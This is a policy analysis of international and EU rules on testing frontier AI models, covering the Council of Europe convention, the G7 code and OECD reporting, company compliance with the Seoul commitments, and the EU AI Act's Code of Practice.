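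The treaty is also weaker for private companies than for governments. In the Council of Europe's final draft, each party has to apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts" and declare how it intends to do so. It can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures".

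Three parties' declarations show what this choice means in practice. The Dutch government's treaty database reproduces them in its entry for the treaty, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway will apply the obligations to private actors, so the clause on testing will cover them. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures, which its declaration does not describe. The EU will apply the obligations to companies by enforcing the AI Act, which it had already passed, so the treaty adds little or nothing to the testing that developers in the EU already have to do.

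Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the available negotiating documents and found that the level of protection fell during the treaty negotiations, including in the treaty's approach to risk. Making a text binding can have this effect, because governments that would willingly sign a demanding declaration have a reason to remove the demands once they might have to meet them.

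### One ratification out of five

The Convention is not in force. According to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, it needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait.

The Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories in late October 2026 but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). No further ratification appears to have followed by early December. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four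 remaining ratifications must come from member states. If all four had arrived on 5 December 2026, the treaty would have taken effect on 1 April 2027.

Fifteen of the signatories are member states, so plenty of them could still ratify. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have also signed without ratifying. If the United States did ratify, it could choose "other appropriate measures" for its AI companies.

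In legalization theory's notation, the Convention would be roughly [O,–,–] once in force, meaning that it would be binding but imprecise about testing, with little outside authority to interpret it. Once it has enough parties, they could add a precise protocol on testing, as governments added a precise protocol to the equally general ozone convention.

### What the G7 code asks developers to do

Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process during its 2023 G7 presidency. On 30 October that year, G7 leaders issued eleven guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct with eleven matching actions. The code is voluntary, and governments may implement the actions in different ways.

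The code's first action contains most of its guidance on testing. Under it, developers should use a variety of internal tests and independent external ones, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. They should test in secure environments at several points in a system's life, particularly before release, and document what they do. The code lists risks to consider "as appropriate", including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

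Three other actions support testing:

- After release, developers should look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse.
- They should publish reports on significant new systems, including details of the safety evaluations they ran.
- They should adopt and disclose policies for managing risk.

The remaining seven concern information-sharing between organisations, security, labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, work on global problems, technical standards, and protection of personal data and intellectual property.

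The G7 code is much more precise about testing than the OECD principles, and on several points more precise than the Bletchley Declaration. It identifies dangers to test for and calls for outside testers. But it has no thresholds, and a developer that found a serious danger would only have to take "appropriate" steps to reduce it. It is classified as [–,p,–], the same as the Seoul commitments, although those do include thresholds.

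Parts of the G7 code's list of risks came from companies' earlier promises. In July 2023, leading American developers made voluntary commitments at the White House that described weapons risks in terms of lower "barriers to entry" and listed models' ability to copy themselves as a risk. The G7 code repeated both ideas in very similar words three months later, so G7 governments were partly asking companies to do what several of the largest had already said they would do.

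### A questionnaire for companies

In February 2025, the OECD launched a reporting framework for the G7 code. To show that it follows the code, an organisation answers a long questionnaire in its own words, and the OECD publishes the answers.

The first of the questionnaire's seven parts covers how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks, including how it defines and classifies them, how it tests whether a system is ready to move beyond development, and whether it uses outside experts. The questions mostly ask for a description of practice, so a company can answer fully without giving any test results. It can also describe a weak testing programme without falling short of any standard. The OECD does not audit the answers.

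Twenty organisations took part in the first round in 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a large group of Japanese companies, but not Meta, xAI or any leading Chinese developer. Voluntary reporting often has this problem, since the companies most willing to describe their testing are likely to be those that do it reasonably well.

The OECD analysed the first round of questionnaire responses in September 2025. It found that many respondents used adversarial testing and that some used AI tools to help evaluate their systems. Larger technology companies tended to be further ahead in marking AI-generated content. These findings describe what companies say they do, and they cannot show whether the code changed anything, because the largest developers were already running adversarial tests and publishing some results before the questionnaire existed.

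The reports could still help lawmakers. They show which practices several companies already describe as normal. A company that has told the OECD it routinely runs a test would find it awkward to tell a legislature that the test is impractical. Because the companies answer the same questions, their reports are also easier to compare than policies that each company has organised in its own way.

### Where governments have used the code

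Japan has made the most practical use of the G7 code. In April 2024, two ministries put its content into guidelines for businesses, which are also voluntary. In May 2025, parliament passed the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology. The act requires the government to prepare guidelines in line with international norms, and the G7 code is an obvious candidate for one of those norms, given Japan's part in creating it. Companies must cooperate with the government's policies, and the government can investigate harmful uses of AI and give advice. But the act has no penalties and does not require frontier developers to run any particular test.

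Japan's law therefore legally requires the government to write guidance, but following that guidance is voluntary. Pasqua groups Japan with India and Australia as countries that rely mainly on soft law, and warns that where no binding rules exist, "compliance can lag". The act adds very little binding obligation for developers deciding how to test a model, although it could be counted as a case of hardening because it is a binding text that draws on international norms.

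In the EU, governments first invoked the G7's work as an alternative to binding rules. In November 2023, while negotiators were finishing the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for developers of foundation models, initially without sanctions, and suggested that the codes could follow the G7 principles. The proposal failed, and the final Act imposes legal duties on those developers. Under the Act, the officials who oversee the EU Code of Practice must also take "international approaches" into account. That phrase covers the G7 code, but also the Seoul commitments and various technical standards. The clause shows that EU legislators wanted the drafters to consider international work, but it does not show that the drafters used the G7's.

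By the autumn of 2026, governments were citing the code as background when they signed new agreements. Four of the seven G7 governments (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom) signed November's Paris Declaration, which credits the Hiroshima process as groundwork, but none of them promised to make companies follow the code or complete the OECD's questionnaire.

Of these examples, the Japanese business guidelines and the OECD questionnaire are documented uses, because officials drew on the code's content to create them. The Franco-German-Italian proposal would have been another use, and an important one, but it failed. The Paris Declaration only mentions the code. The EU's clause on international approaches falls between a mention and a use. It would count as a use if a draft or a drafter's account tied a particular passage of the Code of Practice to the Hiroshima process.

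### Does reporting lead to obligation or replace it?

Supporters of voluntary frameworks often describe them as a stage on the way to law. Pasqua calls soft law a "living laboratory" in which governments can try out ideas such as risk assessments and audits before making them compulsory. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen are more cautious in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*. They would prefer a treaty, but think that governments cannot wait for one and should build voluntary arrangements that a later treaty could use. They also note that soft law can be an alternative to a treaty as well as a precursor.

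In principle, voluntary reporting could plausibly be a halfway stage to binding rules. The OECD has already done some of the work of regulation by agreeing questions, persuading large companies to answer them and setting up a place to publish the answers. A government could pass a short statute making filing compulsory, then require the answers to be true, and later set minimum standards for the practices they describe. Each step would be smaller than writing a testing law from scratch.

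A voluntary report can also make a law seem unnecessary. A minister under pressure to regulate can point to the published answers, and a company can argue that more rules would duplicate work it already does. The company's argument has some force, since Faveri and colleagues report that firms already struggle to tell which of the many AI frameworks they should follow. In 2023, before the questionnaire existed, France, Germany and Italy made a version of the argument that voluntary measures can take the place of law.

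So far, there is little evidence that voluntary reporting is a halfway stage to binding rules on testing. The EU passed the AI Act in June 2024, eight months before the OECD launched its reporting framework, so the reports cannot have been a step towards it. California's S.B. 53 turned voluntary disclosure into a legal duty, but it did this by requiring companies to publish and follow their own safety frameworks. None of the EU, Californian or Japanese laws requires a company to complete the OECD's questionnaire. Japan has done more than any other country to promote the code, but it still relies on voluntary guidance where others use binding rules.

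Substitution is hard to prove too, because Japan might have chosen a light law even if the G7 had never written a code. The evidence would be better if a government withdrew or weakened a testing bill and gave the OECD reports as its reason. A law that made the questionnaire compulsory, or a regulator that used a company's answers against it, would support the opposite view.

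## Did companies keep the testing promises they made in Seoul?

The Seoul commitments are easier to check than the G7 code because the companies agreed to a deadline. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the AI summit in France, which opened on 10 February 2025. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies that eventually signed had published one. The companies have done worse on two harder promises: to set thresholds clear enough to show when a model has crossed them, and to stop if they couldn't keep a model's risks below those thresholds.

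### What the companies signed

AGORA's copy of the commitments groups eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes: companies manage risk, are accountable and are transparent.

Five of the eight paragraphs are about managing risk. Companies promise to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying that model or system". The promise to assess risks before release is the firmest one on testing, because the promise to assess them before and during training applies only "as appropriate". The wording on outside testing is looser. Assessments should consider "internal and external evaluations as appropriate", with independent evaluators and home governments as examples of who might run the external ones.

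Companies must also explain how they chose their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable risk. If a model reaches a threshold, companies will continue "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Each company therefore sets the limit, runs the tests and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough.

The accountability outcome is a single paragraph in which companies commit to adhere to the first five paragraphs and assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to the work, all within the company.

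Under the transparency outcome, companies will publish how they are implementing the commitments, unless the harm from added risk or from revealing "sensitive commercial information" would outweigh the benefit to society. Each company judges this for itself. It should still share the withheld details with trusted actors such as its home government, again "as appropriate". Companies must also explain how outsiders are involved, if at all, in assessing their risks.

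The commitments also let signatories change their approach as the science develops, if they publish their reasons. The commitments apply only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a developer a year behind its rivals could argue that none of its models are covered.

### Promises from 2023

Much of this predated the Seoul summit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed safety frameworks in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the first one, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, began as a pilot that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had frameworks by the time of the summit.

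Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces much of the text. On testing, companies promised a "detailed red-teaming regime" for major public releases that drew on independent experts. The tests were to cover cyber capabilities as well as the weapons and self-copying risks that the G7 code later repeated. Companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, so they already expected law to replace at least some of them.

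The preamble to the Seoul commitments lists eight "current best practices". These are the eight White House commitments, shortened but in the same order, from internal and external red-teaming to using AI for "the world's greatest challenges". The Seoul text is almost certainly based on the White House document. Nine of the sixteen original Seoul signatories had already made those promises in Washington. The list extended this American arrangement to the other seven, including Mistral AI, xAI, Naver and Zhipu AI.

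### Who published a framework

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, reported that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled the whole commitment. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. Some of the ten had published something, including xAI, which had a draft that month and released the final version in August. Ten of the original signatories have since published a framework. At most nine of these were finished on time, because xAI's was still a draft, and at least six were, because six companies had fulfilled the whole commitment.

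Four more companies joined just before the deadline. MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, reported on 7 February that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had signed. Nvidia and Magic have published frameworks, but MiniMax and 01.AI had not when METR compiled its list.

The other companies without a framework in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* are Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI. IBM has summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR doesn't count either as a framework for severe risks.

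Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. In November, Mistral was nevertheless able to sign the Paris Declaration, which credits the Seoul company commitments as groundwork.

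### What the frameworks contain

METR compared the twelve frameworks in December 2025. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework had none of the three. Under the Seoul text, companies can base thresholds on other factors, such as estimates of risk, so a framework without capability thresholds doesn't necessarily break the commitment. The text contains no alternative to the promise to stop, so that promise is harder to reinterpret.

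*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the same twelve documents in more detail. It scored each company from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and gave commitments qualified by "may" or "as appropriate" lower marks than firm promises. The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and Cohere last with 8%. G42, an Emirati company, came third, but the researchers' own organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write G42's framework.

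These scores are not compliance rates, because the researchers call their benchmark aspirational and the Seoul signatories never promised to match the nuclear industry. A company would score 54% if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had written on each criterion, so companies could improve their frameworks a good deal by copying one another, without waiting for better science.

Some of the criteria directly concern promises in the Seoul text. The companies agreed that it should be possible to tell when a model has crossed a threshold, although the text doesn't specify who should be able to tell. Yet all twelve scored below 25% on defining, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. None scored above 25% on having outsiders vet its evaluation methods, and none promised to let outside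 evaluators report their findings without interference. The companies did better on their procedures for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%.

### A framework is not a test

According to *new voluntary commitments ai seoul summit*, a forum post from when the companies signed, people pay "almost no attention" to what safety frameworks say or whether companies follow them. A company can publish a good framework and then run poor tests, skip them or ignore the results. It can also test carefully and write little about it. Stelling and colleagues accept that their scores could therefore be too high or too low, and that without independent audits outsiders can't tell which companies' scores are wrong.

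xAI's record shows how a plan and practice can diverge. The company's framework promised to share evaluation results, but xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Grok 4's results on cyber evaluations also exceeded the thresholds in xAI's February draft. The final framework, published the month after Grok 4's release, no longer contained those thresholds.

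The Future of Life Institute grades frameworks and testing separately. A panel of seven experts reviewed evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Their "risk assessment" grade covers the tests a company has run, including dangerous-capability evaluations and outside testing before release. The table shows these grades beside the SaferAI scores for the seven Seoul signatories in the index.

| Company | Framework score, December 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 | Risk assessment grade, July 2026 |
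|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | D- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | None published | D- | F |
| Mistral AI | None published | F | F |

Companies with better frameworks also tend to test better, so a company's framework is some evidence of how well it tests. The table can't show that writing a framework improves testing, because a company with a large safety team is likely to do both well. The match also isn't exact, since Anthropic has the best framework but the Future of Life Institute ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its wider range of evaluations and outside testers. Despite two years of promises, the highest grade for testing is a C+.

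### The study of the White House commitments

The Seoul preamble repeats the White House commitments, so the study by Wang and colleagues is also a partial check on the promises made in Seoul. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the text, and applied them to all 16 White House signatories. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 judgments, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments was a major source of disagreement.

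The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that joined in September. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to what the companies had promised, in which case the commitments explain less of the group's higher scores.

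Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The researchers give the average as 17% in their abstract and 23% in their results, because they counted Palantir as a zero in the abstract but gave it full marks in the table of scores. Companies averaged 34% on incentives for outsiders to report flaws and 35% on red-teaming. Seven companies had published evidence of internal red-teaming and eight of external red-teaming, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of covering all the risks the commitment named. The best score was 92%, for watermarking and other ways of marking AI-generated content, but half the companies met that requirement by default because they made no audio or image models.

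The study measures what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could have kept the others and received no points for them. Cohere, for example, got credit for external red-teaming but not for internal red-teaming, which probably reflects gaps in its documents more than in its testing. Companies may also have good reason to keep secret how they protect their model weights. The scoring was generous in other ways, since the researchers gave points for minimal steps even when a company's other actions conflicted with them. They also had no scores from before July 2023, so the study can't show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior.

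### Companies rewrite their promises

A company can also stay in compliance by weakening its commitments. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. In February 2025, xAI committed to having external red teams test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders more complete versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that doubles the pace of AI research relative to 2020–2024. In the next version, it replaced the number with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which is much harder to test against. It also let itself consider how much risk a model would add beyond what competitors' models already posed.

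Some revisions added substance. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and models used only inside the company, according to the Future of Life Institute's index. But the institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approaches their red lines. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

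Anthropic removed its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026 and published a long explanation. The Seoul text allows approaches to "evolve" if the company gives its reasons, so Anthropic followed the procedure for making changes. It is more doubtful that Anthropic kept the substance of its Seoul commitments. The promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks has no exception for a company whose competitors continue. Anthropic could argue that a pause is only one approach to managing risk, so a company may revise it. But if the clause on evolving approaches covers that promise, it covers every promise in the document, and a signatory could drop any of them by publishing an explanation.

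xAI and Google DeepMind have a weaker defence for their changes, because they weakened some commitments without a clear public justification, and the Seoul text requires one.

### More access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluation has improved more than the frameworks suggest. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff members had access similar to its own employees', and compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

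OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Ten months before Anthropic's announcement, no company's framework promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Both arrangements go well beyond the Seoul text, which commits companies to external red-teaming and to considering outside evaluations "as appropriate", but doesn't promise evaluators this kind of access or the freedom to publish. However, the arrangements cover two companies that were already among the best at testing. Redactions and delays matter most when a finding is embarrassing, and the Seoul commitments wouldn't prevent either company from ending the access.

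### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest voluntary text that leading AI companies helped write is much less specific. In September 2026, King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, arranged further confidential talks. The foundation published the resulting principles on 4 December in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). Participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed.

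Under the ten principles, AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", and developers must address "potential existential risks", as quoted in Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that humans should remain responsible for the most consequential decisions. The foundation says the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. Its announcement sets no deadline for companies and names nobody to check on them.

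The principles rate [–,–,–] on obligation, precision and delegation, the same as the Bletchley Declaration and below Seoul's [–,p,–]. They weren't meant to be a testing standard, so the low rating is hardly a failure. But they include no commitment for companies to publish anything by a set date, and an outside group could not grade compliance with them as the Midas Project did for Seoul. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them but said engineers would have to put them into practice, including by testing and monitoring systems as they change.

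### Did the promises fail, or did laws copy them?

Critics of voluntary commitments have plenty of evidence. Eight of twenty signatories had not published a framework for severe risks ten months after the deadline, and four leading developers later weakened the promise that would have been most burdensome to them. Nobody penalized either group. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI and judged voluntary company commitments to have the weakest institutional design, even though they are the ones in operation for the most capable systems.

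Defenders can reply that the commitments led more companies to publish frameworks. Three companies had frameworks before Seoul, and seven more of the original signatories, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, published one after signing. Several might have done so anyway, as customers and regulators took more interest in severe risks, but the deadline could explain why companies without a framework wrote one by early 2025. Rules in the EU and California now rely on these frameworks.

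These two claims are compatible because they concern different promises. Companies mostly kept the promise to publish, which takes little effort and is easy to check, and legislators could copy it because they had examples to work from. Companies did much worse on setting measurable thresholds and on stopping, where compliance might mean delaying a product while a competitor releases one. The commitments gave legislators a model for a document, but much less evidence that companies would follow it when doing so was expensive.

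Both the frameworks and the list of best practices existed before Seoul, so the summit's contribution was a wider group of signatories and a deadline. Later improvements may have had more to do with law, since the Future of Life Institute reports that five leading developers published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in Europe and the United States approached.

At the Seoul summit, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The companies' record since then supports him, but regulation that fines companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. xAI changed many of its commitments from "would" to "may" a month before California's governor signed S.B. 53.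 A cautious lawyer would recommend that change, but the timing doesn't show that the bill was the reason for it.

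## How did the European Union make testing a legal duty?

The testing promises that companies made in Seoul were not legally binding. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models have had a legal duty to test them since 2 August 2025. The EU AI Act states this duty in one sentence, and most of the detail is in the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply.

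### One sentence in the Act

The duty covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models at or beyond the current frontier whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold.

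*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by carrying out and documenting adversarial testing. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The article does not list the dangers to test for, set a pass mark or mention outside evaluators.

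Recital 114 in the Act's preamble says that evaluation should happen, particularly before a model's first release, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Why following the Code doesn't prove compliance

Legislators left the details to later texts. European standards bodies may eventually write a harmonised standard for testing these models. A developer that followed it would have a "presumption of conformity", meaning officials would have to treat the developer as compliant on every point the standard covered unless they could show otherwise.

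Until such a standard exists, developers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but this gives them less protection than a standard would. Following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", according to the final text reproduced on *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial website by one of the drafting group's vice-chairs.

Suppose officials think a company's tests for biological risks were too easy. If the company had followed a harmonised standard, the officials would have to show that it had misapplied the standard or that the standard didn't cover the problem. If it had followed the Code, it could offer that as evidence, but the officials could still decide that its tests fell short of the Act.

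A company can also ignore the Code and show that it complies by "other appropriate methods", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may still judge companies that never signed against the Code's text. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects companies to sign the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

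Article 55 is binding and enforceable but vague. In legalization theory's notation, that is roughly [O,–,D], meaning high obligation, low precision and high delegation. The Code adds precision but no obligation of its own, so the two together are roughly [O,p,D], with moderate precision.

### Nine months of drafting

In autumn 2024 the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Three of their four working groups wrote the safety and security chapter, which covers testing. Yoshua Bengio, who had said in Seoul that the company commitments would need regulation alongside them, chaired one of those three groups.

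The chairs published successive drafts and invited comments from companies, civil society and researchers. The *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) gave participants until 28 November 2024 to respond, two weeks after the draft came out. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which the chairs released in March 2025, no longer included the key performance indicators, which would have given officials specific measures of whether a company was keeping each commitment. It had sixteen commitments for developers of systemic-risk models. The final Code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, has ten such commitments.

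Some of the six missing commitments still appear elsewhere in the text. Outside assessment had its own commitment in the third draft and is now in an appendix on evaluation methods. Protection for staff who report risks also had its own commitment, but non-retaliation appears in the final version only as an example of a "healthy risk culture".

### What developers must test, and how

Signatories must assess four risks for every covered model:

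- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

They must also look for other systemic risks that their particular model might pose.

The developer must carry out a full assessment before releasing a model, and again if it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests at trigger points it sets in advance, for example after a certain amount of training.

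The evaluators need relevant expertise, enough computing power and enough time. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of a reasonable period. Evaluators also need suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, because an attacker may get around the safeguards on the public version. For the same reason, evaluators must work at least as hard to draw out dangerous capabilities as a plausible attacker would.

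Companies still choose their own thresholds, which the Code calls systemic risk tiers. But the tiers for the four listed risks must be measurable and defined by capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. A signatory may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin. The Code uses the word "appropriate" even more often than the Seoul commitments do, but defines it as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A regulator can at least argue about whether a measure meets that definition.

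### One model, from notification to report

Suppose a company that has signed the Code learns on 4 January 2027 that a training run will pass 10^25 operations. The model will be the company's first to pass that threshold, and the company plans to release it on 1 June. The table shows a schedule that would comply.

| Date in 2027 | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 18 January | Notifies the Commission, on the last day of the Act's two-week limit |
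| 15 February | Confirms its safety framework, four weeks after notifying |
| 22 February | Gives the AI Office the unredacted framework, within five business days |
| 22 February to 19 March | Holds a public call for outside evaluators |
| 5 to 30 April | Runs the full evaluations, with outside evaluators working in parallel |
| May | Compares the results with its risk tiers, adds safeguards, retests and decides |
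| 1 June | Releases the model and gives the AI Office a Model Report |
| 1 December | Updates the report, if the model has changed and is still among its most capable |

The April and May steps matter most. For biological weapons, for example, the company might set a tier at which the model substantially helps untrained people complete difficult laboratory tasks. Its testers give one group of volunteers the model without safeguards and another group only the internet, then compare their success. If the result falls within the tier's safety margin, the company adds filters, has testers try to break them, and assesses the risk again. It may release the model once it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

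The Model Report has to explain that judgment and the conditions under which it would stop being valid. It also contains all the evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can use the samples to check whether a low score reflects a harmless model or a badly designed test.

The company has to test the model before release, but it does not need the AI Office's approval to release it, and official scrutiny mostly comes afterwards. The report is due only by the day of release, so officials may first read it when the public already has access. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, on 22 June in this example, as long as the company sends a shorter interim report without delay.

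The public may see much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive details.

### Do outsiders have to test the model?

The wording of Article 55 allows a company to run every test itself, but signatories of the Code have agreed that qualified independent evaluators must also test the model. An evaluator that depends on the company financially or operationally does not count as independent, which might rule out one that earned most of its income from one developer.

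The Code allows two exceptions to outside testing. Under one, a company can skip it for a risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or that came out before the Code. The new model's benchmark scores must be no higher than the older model's, apart from minor differences that don't materially add to the risk. This exception suits a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, but a model that advances the frontier shouldn't qualify.

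The exception for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator is easier to abuse. They have to search early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and account for the extra uncertainty when they assess the risk. But each company decides who is qualified and what terms to offer. A company that offered poor terms could fail to find an evaluator and still claim the exception, although it would have to justify this in its report.

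After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of findings for more than 30 business days. In December 2025, no company promised as much in its own safety framework.

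During the drafting, industry lobbyists proposed that the Code merely encourage outside assessment, and only when a model posed additional risks, the company lacked enough expertise of its own and it could find qualified assessors. A reasonable argument for this is that few organisations can test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks, and another is that every extra person with access to a model without safeguards is a security risk. There is also a legal objection to the Code's rule, because the Act's recital treats internal and external testing as alternatives, while the Code normally requires both.

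The argument for requiring outside evaluators is that a developer has a commercial interest in finding its own model safe. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter from three civil society groups, which point out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and want the EU to be able to verify claims such as evaluation results. Internal expertise doesn't remove this conflict of interest, since the experts work for the company. The shortage of evaluators is a better objection, but the Code already has an exception for it. The legal objection matters less while the Code is voluntary, though it would matter a good deal if the Commission penalised a company that had never signed the Code for testing without outside evaluators.

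The Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if a company's answers are insufficient or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk.

### The list of dangers came through the G7

Recital 110 partly explains the Act's clause on international approaches by listing dangers that "international approaches have so far identified". These include lower barriers to entry for weapons development, offensive cyber capabilities, and models "making copies of themselves". The G7 code of October 2023 describes the same dangers in nearly identical words. EU officials had taken part in the G7's Hiroshima process, and the wording is too close for coincidence, although the recital does not name the G7.

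The Code's drafters cited this recital and the clause on international approaches when they chose the four risks that signatories must assess. The phrase "barriers to entry" passed from the White House commitments of July 2023 to the G7 code, the AI Act and the Code of Practice within two years. This is the best-documented case of international soft law shaping a testing requirement. The soft law shaped the list of things to test for, but the rules on methods, access and reporting have no equivalent in the G7 text.

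The evidence that the Seoul commitments shaped the Code is weaker. The final Code mentions neither the Seoul commitments nor the G7 code by name. It shares Seoul's basic design of company frameworks and thresholds, but that design is older than Seoul, and the drafters could have taken it from the companies themselves. Bengio's involvement shows that at least one leading drafter knew the commitments well, but not that the drafters used them. A draft that credited Seoul for a particular measure would be much better evidence.

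The final text names the network of government institutes once. When developers list possible risks, they must consider information from initiatives "such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes", if the AI Office has endorsed those initiatives for this purpose. This gives the network a smaller role than the first draft suggested, in which the chairs counted standards and metrics from safety institutes among the international approaches they would consider.

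### Who signed

About two dozen companies had signed the code of practice by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Most small signatories have no model that the safety chapter covers. The chairs who wrote that chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 developers, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years unless the Commission changed it.

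Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer had signed by then either. They must all still comply with Article 55 if they offer a covered model in the EU.

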